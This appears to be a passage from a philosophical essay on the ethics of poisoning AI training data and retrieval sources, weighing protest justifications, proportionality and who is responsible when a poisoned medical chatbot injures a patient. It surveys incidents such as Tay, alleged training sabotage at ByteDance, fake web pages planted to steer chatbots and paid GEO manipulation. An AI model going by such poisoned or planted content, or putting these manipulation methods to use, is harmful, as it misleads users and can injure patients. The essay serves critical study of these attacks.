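This is a better defence of covert poisoning than Tanner and colleagues give, because it does not depend on the poisoner appealing to the public. Poison Fountain's talk of weapons fits militant action much more closely than civil disobedience. But Rawls's militants believe that the existing order is deeply unjust, which is a strong claim about a country where opponents of AI can sue, publish and vote. People who hid runaways deceived the slave catchers, whereas a poisoner deceives the developer and, through the developer, every clinic and patient who relies on the model.

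Other forms of uncivil protest show why it matters whether the people affected know about the protest. Some activists drive metal spikes into trees to stop loggers from felling them. Because a spike can injure the worker whose saw hits it, spikers have often warned the logging company, which has a reason to leave the trees alone if it believes the warning. Some theorists compare a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with requests, to a sit-in, provided that only volunteers' computers take part. The website's users know that it is down, and it comes back when the protesters stop. A poisoned model, by contrast, seems to work normally and stays poisoned until somebody finds out.

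### Harm to people who trust the model

Tanner and colleagues, who defend poisoning, themselves raise the objection about bystanders. They admit that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. In their example of salt in the sugar bowl, the bystander is a hotel guest, who tastes the salt at once, whereas someone using a poisoned model may not notice the error.

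Protesters usually answer that they do not want anybody to get hurt. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, gives this answer some support. It allows a person to cause harm they foresee but do not intend, provided that the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the harm is not the means of achieving it, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. In the standard example, a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die, may be justified, while a pilot who bombs those people to break the enemy's morale is not.

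Protesters who want models to become too unreliable to be worth building have trouble meeting the third condition. Their plan works only if users run into errors and then complain or leave, so the users' bad experience is a means to the goal and not a side effect. Serious injury isn't part of the means, because the plan would work just as well if every user spotted the mistake in time. The doctrine might therefore excuse an injury as unintended while condemning the errors. But if lying about a drug dose is wrong in itself, as most people would say, the doctrine wouldn't excuse planting a false dose even if the resulting injury were unintended.

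The artist's position depends on her aim. If she only wants the company to leave her pictures out, the user's spoiled picture is a side effect, but if she hopes customers will get so many bad pictures that they abandon the product, she is using the spoiled pictures to achieve her aim.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that soldiers must not only avoid intending harm to civilians but also try to reduce it, even at some risk to themselves. For a poisoner, this would mean avoiding subjects where a mistake can injure someone, recording every alteration, and warning people about the poisoning even if that makes it less effective.

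### An example with invented numbers

Proportionality, the last condition, is easier to judge with figures, even made-up ones. Suppose 300 illustrators cloak their pictures to make an image company pay for licences. There is a 10 percent chance that the company uses enough of the pictures to change its model. If it does, 50,000 people each get a useless picture and waste about $2 worth of time, and there is a 10 percent chance that the company gives in and pays each illustrator the $5,000 it already owed them.

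Suppose another group of 300 tries to win the same payments by publishing false pages about medicines. The chances stay the same, but one in every 1,000 people who get a bad answer suffers an injury valued at $100,000. The average harm is then $100 for each of the 50,000 people who get a bad answer.

| Invented figures | Cloaked pictures | False medical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the data changes the model | 10% | 10% |
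| People who then get a bad result | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Average harm to each | $2 | $100 |
| **Expected harm** | **$10,000** | **$500,000** |
| Chance that the company then pays | 10% | 10% |
| Value of the payments | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **Expected good** | **$15,000** | **$15,000** |

In these two cases, the size of the harm to each person determines whether poisoning does more good than harm. The illustrators' campaign does slightly more good than harm, while the medical campaign does more than 30 times as much harm as good. Even if the company were certain to pay once its model went wrong, the medical campaign's expected good would be only $150,000.

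The illustrators' campaign narrowly passes the test, but it too would fail if the chance that the company pays were below about 7 percent. Nobody has good evidence about that chance, and campaigners are likely to overestimate it.

If a poisoning campaign does good only by damaging the model, the chance that its data gets into the model doesn't affect whether the campaign is proportionate. That chance scales the expected harm and the expected good equally, so a campaign that is disproportionate at a 10 percent chance is equally disproportionate at 1 percent.

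Passing the test is also just a minimum requirement. The 50 injured patients gain nothing from anyone's licence fees, and many philosophers would reject the trade-off even if the total benefit exceeded the total harm.

Poison Fountain's makers would enter a far larger figure for the good. If the survival of eight billion people is at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance of securing it is worth eight lives, and a one-in-a-million chance is worth 8,000. But no one knows which of these chances is closer to the truth, or whether faulty models would make a disaster more likely. If a guess like that can settle the matter, it can justify almost anything, including bombing data centres, which Landymore notes some people have called for.

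At the other extreme, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who ran the experiment with research agents, say in *Distributed Denial of Science* that they do not advocate planting false research data under any circumstances. The figures support a rule close to that for medical research, but it would be too strict for an illustrator poisoning their own drawings.

### Whether the filters excuse the poisoner

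It is a weak excuse for a protester to say that the developer's filters will catch the poison anyway, because filters reduce the good the protest can do as much as they reduce the harm. Someone who only wants to make a gesture could publish a harmless falsehood instead.

The excuse is also factually shaky, because much of Poison Fountain's code got through the curation process that Zhang and colleagues tried. Where the filters do work, the company ends up without the data, a result the protesters could have achieved by withholding it, with no risk to anybody.

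### Taking without consent

If an artist posts pictures for human visitors and a company takes them against her wishes, the company has little right to complain if they damage its model. But this argument does not cover material made to be taken. Poison Fountain works only if crawlers collect its material, so its makers can hardly object that companies took it without consent.

The company's wrongdoing also doesn't take away its users' right to complain, unless they share in the wrong. Delmas offers some support for the idea that they do, since she argues, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that people who take part in exploitative arrangements have a duty to stop benefiting from them. On this view, someone who makes free illustrations with a model trained on unpaid work is not wholly innocent and may have to put up with worse illustrations. But only a very harsh view would let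 them suffer an injury for it, and a patient who uses a clinic's chatbot may not know how it was trained.

### Refusals and warnings

Artists and website owners can refuse to let AI companies crawl their work before they resort to poisoning it. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than one million customers of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. They also cite research on C4, a public text corpus, which found that more than 28 percent of its most important and actively maintained sources put full restrictions on crawlers between 2023 and 2024. The case for obfuscation rests partly on the claim that people have no way to opt out, and this evidence weakens that claim.

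Refusal doesn't always work, however, because some restrictions are only requests that a crawler can ignore. An artist who posts on a large platform doesn't control its settings, and no setting protects a picture that a fan has copied to another site. Refusals also affect other people, since propaganda then makes up a larger share of the text developers can still collect. An artist who has tried refusal and still finds her work in a training corpus has a reasonable case for cloaking what she posts next.

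An artist can add a machine-readable warning that her pictures are cloaked. A company that respects the warning won't use them, so she gets what she wanted and no user gets a wrong image. If a warning in the invented example cut the chance that the company used the pictures from 10 percent to 1 percent, the expected harm would fall from $10,000 to $1,000. The illustrators would also lose most of their hope of forcing the company to pay, which would matter to a group that wanted to bargain but not to an artist who only wanted to keep her work out of the model.

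An effective warning would defeat the purpose of a project like Poison Fountain, which achieves nothing if companies stay away. A company that ignores an artist's warning and trains on the pictures anyway knows that they may damage its model, so it cannot blame the artist alone for what its customers receive.

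## Arguments about who is responsible for a poisoned model

The injured patient in the clinic case will want to know who is responsible, whatever the poisoner's motive was. Since 2004, some philosophers have argued that when a learning machine causes harm, sometimes nobody is responsible. They had in mind machines that go wrong without anyone wanting them to. In the clinic case, somebody wanted the model to go wrong, which removes much of the puzzle but also lets every other party blame the poisoner.

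### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer tells the buyer, usually in a manual, how the machine will behave, and a buyer who uses it as directed is responsible for the result. People who burn down their own house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

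Learning machines don't fit this arrangement because neither side can predict what they will do. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. The best its programmers could do was set it to raise false alarms rather than miss a cancer, so he thinks it would be unjust to blame them when it diagnoses cancer in a healthy person. Society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

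In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that he thinks such a weapon has too little autonomy to be responsible itself but enough to excuse its developers and commanders. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the civilian deaths in it.

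### What a poisoner changes

Matthias says that programmers who build learning machines transfer part of their control to the environment the machine learns from. A language model learns mostly from the web, and the poisoner is a person on the web who tries to take that control. At least one person who caused the patient's injury therefore meets the ordinary conditions for blame.

Matthias's argument also protects the other parties less than it seems to. It is strongest for machines that keep learning during use. The clinic's model had stopped learning before release, so the developer could test the finished product. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. He also points out that nobody can supervise the cancer program, since it exists for places without experts. Software, however, can check a drug dose against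 a reference almost anywhere.

Some people who poison a model don't expect it to cause a harm such as an overdose. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure and didn't know when one would come, but knew the risk and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that people can be responsible for harm they could no longer control.

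A protester who floods the web with falsehoods on every subject is in much the same position as a driver who runs a red light. The protester can't know which model will repeat which falsehood, but does know that people ask chatbots about medicines. A protester who never thought about this is still responsible, just as a driver who never learned the rule about red lights is still responsible for running one.

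Other poisoners contribute only a little. Suppose a model needs 250 false pages to learn the dose, and 400 people each post one. Each can say that their own page made no difference. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a test of causation that deals with this excuse. A cause has to be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Any 250 of the pages were enough, and 249 would not have been, so everyone whose page reached the training corpus is a cause of the injury, although those who posted in good faith are not to blame for it.

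### Many hands

In 1996 Nissenbaum listed the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three were that people treat software errors as inevitable, that they blame the computer, and that companies own software while refusing liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, apply the list to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They find that many hands has become a bigger problem because developers now reuse each other's models. A company may adapt a model that another company trained, and that model was itself the work of many people. Even so, they think people can trace harm through these layers, given the right technical work.

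All four barriers could keep the patient from holding anyone responsible. The developer might say that every model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy, whose developers can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as an expected error. This excuse is particularly weak for a poisoned model, which may give the same wrong dose to every patient who asks about the drug. An error that was once unavoidable can also become negligent as better tools appear. The clinic might blame the chatbot, an excuse Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The compiler might point to a licence that offers the corpus without any guarantee.

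Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI is the problem of many hands combined with the older question of how groups act. If so, clear duties and good records would help more than a new theory of responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish the responsibility gap from the problem of many hands, using the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what.

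### Too few responsible people or too many

Lauwaert and Oimann deny that AI necessarily creates a responsibility gap. An officer who arms a child soldier can't control what the child does next, but most people would hold the officer responsible if the child killed civilians. Lauwaert and Oimann see no relevant difference between this officer and a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. They think the most obvious person to hold responsible is the user, who went ahead knowing what kinds of accident could happen.

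In the clinic case, however, the user is the patient. Unlike a commander, who exposes other people to danger, the patient risked only their own health and trusted the clinic to have made that risk small. Lauwaert and Oimann's reasoning therefore suggests that responsibility lies with the clinic, which decided to have patients use a fallible system.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He asks who must explain and justify their conduct to the victim, and leaves open who is to blame. He thinks a person must do so if they helped cause the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. If the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him, he would insult the child's parents, who are entitled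 to hear from him what happened.

Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgment. A defender of the gap could also say that an explanation from a blameless person is not what the victim wanted. Kiener replies that critics must show what blame would add once everyone involved has to answer, and he allows for blame if their answers reveal a fault. This reply is persuasive for accidents, but the patient in the clinic case has a deliberate wrongdoer to blame, and an explanation from the clinic does not resolve the patient's complaint against that person.

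On Kiener's account, hundreds of engineers, testers and managers may have to answer for the harm. A victim can't question them all, but picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that people in a suitable position can solve this by volunteering to take responsibility, because it is not unjust to question someone who has agreed to answer. In the clinic case there are only a handful of organisations to question, and the clinic would be the natural volunteer because it has a direct relationship with the patient.

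### Whether a responsibility gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist and see little harm in them. Huzeyfe Demirtas argues that the AI responsibility gap is not new, is inevitable, and gives no reason to avoid AI. Simpler machines have always injured people without anyone being at fault, as when a well-made and well-maintained brake fails. John Danaher even sees some value in gaps. He argues that handing machines some tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, can spare people a heavy moral burden.

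Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar case. They argue that society holds people responsible partly to keep the harm from happening again and partly to affirm that the victim matters. But a programmer may be able to stop a machine from repeating its mistake without punishing anyone, and a community can honour a victim in other ways, such as a funeral. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that blame does as much good as people suppose, and thinks AI does not threaten what is valuable about blame.

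These arguments work much better for accidents than for poisoning. A developer can correct the model, but the poisoner can publish more false pages the next day, so prevention also requires someone to stop the poisoner. Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the clinic, because choosing between a safe dose and a dangerous one is not a tragic choice. A responsibility gap might well be harmless when the cause is the pharmacist's honest misprint, provided that somebody corrects the model and looks after the patient.

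In an earlier paper, which Gogoshin discusses, Danaher warned that people look to the law to satisfy their urge to punish, and may lose trust in it if there is nobody to punish. When a poisoner escapes, people could easily want to punish whoever is nearest instead, such as a nurse who passed on the chatbot's answer.

This disagreement is partly about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon distinguish theories on which people are responsible because they had certain capacities, such as control, from theories on which people are responsible because it is fitting for others to react to them in certain ways. They found no one who held the second view and believed in responsibility gaps. Evidence about whom people blame helps to settle who is responsible on the second view, but on the first it only shows what people think.

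### Whether a deliberate wrongdoer relieves the others

If a bank leaves its vault open overnight and a thief empties it, the thief is to blame for the theft. It is less obvious whether the bank can tell its customers it bears no responsibility because the thief chose to steal.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that people normally trace a harm back to a free and deliberate act and stop there. If one person carelessly creates an opportunity and another knowingly uses it to do harm, the deliberate act breaks the link between the carelessness and the harm. There are good reasons for this view. It treats the wrongdoer as someone who made a choice rather than as a natural hazard. It also protects innocent activities, since a wrongdoer can misuse almost anything, including a public library. And if the view were wrong, a malicious person could make others guilty at will.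 For example, a rival could poison a developer's corpus just to get the developer blamed for the result.

The argument for holding the bank responsible too is that vaults exist to stop thieves. If every theft excused the bank, its duty to lock the vault would lapse in exactly the cases it was meant for. An English court reasoned similarly in 1948, when it held a decorator liable for jewellery stolen from a house where he was working alone. He had left the door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper. The thief is still fully to blame for stealing, but the bank and the decorator are to blame for failing to protect what other people had entrusted to them.

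Hart and Honoré also made an exception for people whose duty was to guard against the wrongdoing, so the two views mostly disagree about who has that duty. The bank has it because its customers rely on it and can't protect the money themselves, the danger is well known, and a lock costs little compared with what the bank earns. The developer of a medical chatbot meets all these conditions, and so does a clinic that offers one to patients. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum where somebody posts a false drug dose meets hardly any of them.

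Developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against poisoning, but not to prevent every attack. In 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules on sale around Chicago, and seven people died. Few people thought the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, was at fault, since drug companies did not then seal their bottles against tampering. A company that sold unsealed capsules a few years later would have had no such excuse. Developers are in a similar position, because they have had clear warnings about poisoned medical text since 2025 and a dose check is their equivalent of a seal.

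The order of events also weakens the developer's excuse. In the bank case, the carelessness comes before the theft. In the clinic case, the poisoner published the false pages before the developer trained on them and decided what to test. No deliberate wrong came between the developer's decision and the overdose. The clinic and the patient acted freely in between, but neither knew about the false dose, so even on Hart and Honoré's view their actions do not break the causal link. An intervening wrongdoer is a stronger excuse for the host, which opened its site before the poisoner used it, and for a compiler that published a list of web addresses before someone bought an expired one and replaced its contents. This excuse also helps a developer who released a clean model that somebody else then altered.

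A poisoner can't escape blame by saying that a competent developer would have caught the false pages, just as someone who cuts a car's brake line can't blame the mechanic who missed it at the next inspection. The excuse is stronger if the developer found out in time. Suppose a protester sends the developer a complete list of false pages before training starts, and the developer trains on them anyway because removing them would delay the release. The developer has knowingly taken the risk, so most of the blame falls on the developer. The protester is still partly to blame for planting the pages, but did a good deal to prevent the injury by disclosing them.

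### Control and knowledge in the clinic case

The table applies the usual conditions for blame to the clinic case. It assumes that the developer trained the model in 2026.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | To blame for the overdose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | Chose the false dose and published it, but could not choose who trained on it | Knew the dose was false and could foresee an overdose | Yes, more than anyone else |
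| Host | Could take the pages down | Probably knew nothing until someone complained | Only if it ignored a complaint |
| Compiler | Chose which sites to copy and what to tell users of the corpus | Knew the web contains falsehoods, but not about this one | Only if it ignored a warning or hid a known weakness |
| Developer | Chose the corpus, the filters and the tests | Had specific warnings about poisoned medical text | Yes, if it left out affordable safeguards |
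| Clinic | Chose what the chatbot was for, but could not inspect the model or corpus | Knew that chatbots make mistakes | Yes, if it let patients act on doses that nothing had checked |
| Patient | Chose to take the drug | Had good reason to trust the clinic | No |

If the compiler gives the corpus away, its responsibility is harder to judge than the table suggests. A volunteer group that publishes web text for researchers earns nothing from it, has no contact with patients, and can't check billions of pages. Blaming the group for the overdose would discourage people from sharing data, and developers would then rely on private collections that outsiders can't examine.

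Giving a corpus away doesn't excuse carelessness, just as a food bank that hands out tins it knows to be spoiled can't defend itself by saying they were free. The compiler should say plainly what it has not checked, publish fingerprints of its files, and act on warnings. Cooper and colleagues note that it is hard to separate the duty to state a component's limits from the duty of others to use it within them. A developer who built a medical product on a corpus labelled as unchecked research material took over the responsibility for checking it, but the compiler shares the blame if it advertised the corpus as suitable for medical use.

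The poisoned model's good benchmark scores excuse the clinic for buying it, but not necessarily for how the clinic used it. A restaurant cooks every chicken thoroughly because it can't see bacteria. Similarly, a clinic that can't inspect a model has more reason to control its use, for example by sending questions about doses to a pharmacist. The clinic has a better excuse if the developer assured it that the chatbot checked every dose against a drug reference, because a small clinic would reasonably believe this.

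If a nurse had asked the question and given the patient the dose, the nurse would also be to blame without a good excuse, because nurses are normally trained to look up unfamiliar doses. A manager who told staff to trust the chatbot and gave them no time to look anything up would deserve much of that blame.

### Luck

Suppose two developers build medical chatbots from the same kind of web text, and neither checks the doses. A poisoner happens to plant false doses on sites that only one of them has copied, and that developer's chatbot injures a patient. The developers were equally careless, but most people would put more blame on the one whose chatbot injured the patient.

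Philosophers call this moral luck, following papers that Williams and Thomas Nagel published in the 1970s. Nagel's puzzle is that people believe nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, yet they blame a reckless driver much more if a child happens to run into the road and is hit. One solution, from Michael Zimmerman, is that the two developers deserve the same amount of blame, but one deserves it for more things. Both are to blame for endangering patients, and one is also to blame for an injury.

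This seems right, so an inspector who penalises missing checks should treat the two developers alike, because a penalty imposed only after an injury would depend on where a poisoner happened to strike. The patient, however, has a claim only against the developer whose model caused the injury. The two developers may not stay equally at fault. Once the injury becomes public, the lucky developer knows what can happen, and if it still adds no checks, its conduct from then on is worse than the other's was.

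### Sharing blame without dividing it

Kiener, again following Zimmerman, rejects the common idea that there is a fixed amount of blame to share, so that blaming the developer would leave less for the poisoner. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death.

The clinic case is different because the overdose needed several contributions. The patient would have been unharmed without the false pages, or if the developer or the clinic had checked the dose. Sara Bernstein argues that in such cases each person's responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution. Kiener replies that she confuses causing part of something with partly causing the whole. A burglar who takes the silver while a partner takes the paintings has caused part of the loss, but each contributor in the clinic case partly caused the whole overdose.

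Kiener still accepts that responsibility may vary with causal contribution, and he agrees with Bernstein that the size of the contribution depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, then the poisoner, the developer and the clinic each contributed fully, because the harm required all three. This is a poor way to rank them, because it treats a clinic that forgot a check the same as someone who published a lie. It is better to compare what each party knew and how easily it could have acted otherwise. On that basis the poisoner deserves the most blame, and the developer's carelessness does not reduce it.

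Damages have to be divided among the responsible parties, because the patient should not collect the full cost of the injury three times. The law has ways to do this, but paying 30 percent of the damages does not make a developer 30 percent to blame.

### Duties that do not depend on blame

After the Tylenol deaths, Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles, although it had not poisoned anyone. Most people would have been appalled if it had refused on the grounds that the killer was to blame.

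Kiener explains duties of this kind with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The developer had every reason to keep false doses out of its chatbot, so once one has got in, the developer should undo as much of the damage as it can. The philosopher Trystan Goetze reaches a similar conclusion in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. Parents apologise and clean up when their child does damage, even if they could not have prevented it, and Goetze thinks that people who build or deploy computer systems have a comparable relationship to those systems.

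The parties have to warn others as well as withdraw the chatbot and take down the pages. The developer should tell every other clinic that uses the model, and the host and compiler should tell anyone who has copied the pages. If a system looks up documents to answer questions, its operator may be able to trace a wrong answer to the text that caused it, and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents a tool for doing this. A wrong dose that a model learned in training is harder to trace.

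It is less clear which patients to warn. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an organisation must answer only to the person its system harmed or to everyone it put at risk. The clinic should warn every patient who asked about the drug, because some may still be taking the wrong dose. Patients who only asked about opening hours probably don't need a letter, but the clinic should tell the public that the chatbot was unsafe.

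Compensation without blame is more controversial. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, it can fairly ask why it should pay for a crime against its own product. The best answer is that somebody has to bear the cost, and the patient is least able to. If an injury costs $1 million and the developer's chatbots answer 10 million questions about medicines, a charge of 10 cents per question would cover it. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A fund that all medical chatbot developers paid into would be fairer than charging one careful developer, because who pays would not depend on which developer the poisoner chose. The fund would need to charge careless developers more, or they would have little reason to improve.

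Sometimes nobody is left who can pay for a harm, for instance when a free model outlives the small company that made it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest a remedy from maritime law. Because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind other companies, a court can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They propose that courts could similarly seize the funds of an ownerless AI agent. Since a chatbot has no money of its own, this would help the clinic's patient only if the law required every medical chatbot to carry insurance.

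### The gaps that remain

A poisoner who knew the dose was false but can't be found leaves a gap in accountability, which Lauwaert and Oimann compare to stepping in chewing gum that a stranger dropped on the pavement. The same gap arises when hundreds of people knowingly poisoned the data and the patient can't prove whose pages the model learned from. In the meantime, a careless developer or clinic must answer for its own failure, but not for the poisoners' lie.

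If the poisoner could not have foreseen an overdose, and every later party took reasonable care, there is a real but partial responsibility gap. A protester whose garbled chess openings somehow led to an overdose would be to blame for sabotage, but nobody would be to blame for the patient's injury. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap can exist when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Such cases should be rare, because few people who spread falsehoods widely can claim that an injury was unforeseeable.

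The pharmacist's honest misprint is the clearest case of a responsibility gap, if everyone was careful, and it involves no poisoning. On Kiener's account, the pharmacist, the developer and the clinic must still explain themselves to the patient, so the gap is only in blame. The gap is wider if blameless people do not have to answer for harm.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also describe a gap in active responsibility, which occurs when people do not know or do not accept what they ought to do to prevent harm. In the clinic case, this happens if the developer assumes that the clinic checks doses while the clinic assumes that the developer does. Neither then has a good excuse for the missing check, because either could have asked the other. A contract that names who checks the dose would close this gap before any patient used the chatbot.

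## Reported incidents and who answered for them

A patient injured by a poisoned chatbot may have good grounds to demand answers from the poisoner, the developer and the clinic, and still get none. Reported incidents are the best evidence of who answers for the harm in practice. Few are clear cases of data poisoning. In each of the five below, somebody corrupted what an AI system learned or read, or a company accused somebody of sabotaging its AI training.

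### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was meant to learn its conversational style from the people it talked to. Some users fed it abuse, and within a day it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst messages required no learning, because Tay would repeat a sentence on request. Tay is therefore only partly an example of data poisoning, though people often call it the first famous case. Microsoft has published too little to show how much the abuse changed what Tay said to other people.

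The messages posted by Microsoft's chatbot Tay harmed the groups they insulted. Much of the abuse came from anonymous message boards, and none of the users involved is known to have been held responsible. Microsoft's corporate vice president Peter Lee apologised in a blog post, blamed a coordinated attack, and accepted responsibility for not having foreseen it, but nobody paid a fine or compensation.

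Microsoft thus accepted blame for its own failure without excusing the attackers, as it should have. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) object in *From Incidents to Insights* that Lee described Twitter as the "logical" place to reach a massive group of users, which treats a debatable decision as obvious. They also found that official responses of this kind promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently.

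### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024, allegedly because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). Social media posts described someone injecting code and altering parameters on a group of computers, then attending meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless" (Fortune, 2024). Nobody has publicly accused Tian of altering training data, so the case is one of alleged training sabotage rather than data poisoning. However, the company sought damages for "poisoning" algorithms, according to Shine's *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle*.

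The posts put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated", according to The Daily Star, and said the interference affected one research project but no official projects or other business. Yet it sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Both positions could be true if the interference wasted a lot of computing and staff time, but ByteDance also had reasons to describe the damage as larger in court than in public.

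A Beijing court accepted the case in November 2024. Suing an intern for such a sum is unusual in China (Insurance Journal, 2024). No judgment appears to have become public by December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven, and there is no sign that Tian has paid or apologised. Meanwhile, a paper Tian co-wrote with ByteDance won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

### The hot-dog champion

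In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website that ranked tech journalists by hot-dog-eating skill. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

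The stunt worked through web retrieval, although the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, presented it as proof that anyone with a website can poison training data. A day is far too short for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. Germain explains, in an article reposted on the discussion site SoylentNews, that some chatbots search the web when they lack details, and that the stunt targeted those searches. Publicity seems to have corrected the falsehood in at least one chatbot. On the day of Schneier's post, a reader asked xAI's Grok about the championship, and it described the page as deliberately fake.

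The stunt harmed hardly anyone. Germain signed the page, and the real journalists on the list had given permission. Google replied that its ranking systems keep search results 99 percent free of spam, and OpenAI said it works to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools. Both added that they tell users their tools can make mistakes, which resembles the excuse Nissenbaum described, that software errors are inevitable. Google later spelled out in its spam policy that manipulating AI answers breaks its rules, according to India TV's *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*.

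### Paid planting in China

Providers in China openly sell this kind of manipulation as generative engine optimisation (GEO). They publish large numbers of promotional articles on popular platforms so that chatbots will find them and recommend the client's product. On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV exposed the trade in its annual consumer rights gala. At CCTV's request, an industry insider bought GEO software from an online shop and invented a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and fake customer reviews. According to China Media Project (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours, and several were doing so three days later.

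This incident also involved manipulating retrieval, not training data. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, describes the articles as an attempt to manipulate what AI retrieves when it answers a question. *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (OECD, 2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, nevertheless says that the firms poison training data. A count of training-data poisoning cases based on such entries would wrongly include this one.

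Nobody could buy an Apollo-9, but the paying clients sold real products. CGTN (2026) reports that one provider said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could place a product among the top three results on almost any AI platform. A three-month subscription to such a service costs from about $520 to $4,765. Some shoppers have presumably bought worse products as a result, although the coverage mentions misled consumers without identifying any individual victim. A buyer who regrets a purchase has little reason to suspect the chatbot's sources.

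CCTV named the provider, Lisi Culture Media, but identified its founder only as "Li". Li said that every business wants to use AI poisoning but doesn't want its competitors to. The clients, who ordered the manipulation and profited from it, mostly stayed anonymous. The coverage mentions no fine, refund or apology. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) records that authorities, the China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu responded with standards and future enforcement.

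The state broadcaster chooses whom to expose at its gala, and while it could shame a marketing firm, it was never likely to investigate state media, whose influence on language models is much better documented. China Media Project notes that Chinese officials also use the phrase "AI poisoning" for supposed attacks by hostile foreign forces, and argues that the state's own shaping of Chinese models is the more insidious manipulation.

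### A false report of Trump's death

A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. Members spread a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group hopes to corrupt models that train on Reddit posts, but a search summary mainly draws on pages it has just found, so the story probably reached the summary through retrieval rather than training.

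The story was easy to disprove and did no known damage beyond misleading some people who searched. A false report about a private person, such as a claim that a doctor had been convicted of a crime, could do far more damage because few other pages would contradict it. AdNews names the group but no individual poster, and there is no report of anyone apologising.

### Who responds after AI incidents

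Five cases chosen because they are notorious can't show what usually happens. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, as of March 2025, and 4,743 news reports about them. They recorded whether the developer and the deployer were known and whether they were the same organisation. Two of the researchers sorted the victims into groups such as users, employees and the general public.

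The developer was also the deployer in almost 45 percent of incidents. The two were known to be different parties in about a quarter, and neither was known in 9.4 percent, which were mostly anonymous deepfakes. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents as responses. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, including Microsoft's post about Tay. In the others, companies replied to journalists or regulators, or victims and lawmakers reacted to the incident.

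| | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 with responses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer are the same | 45% | 33% |
| Neither is known | 9.4% | 29% |

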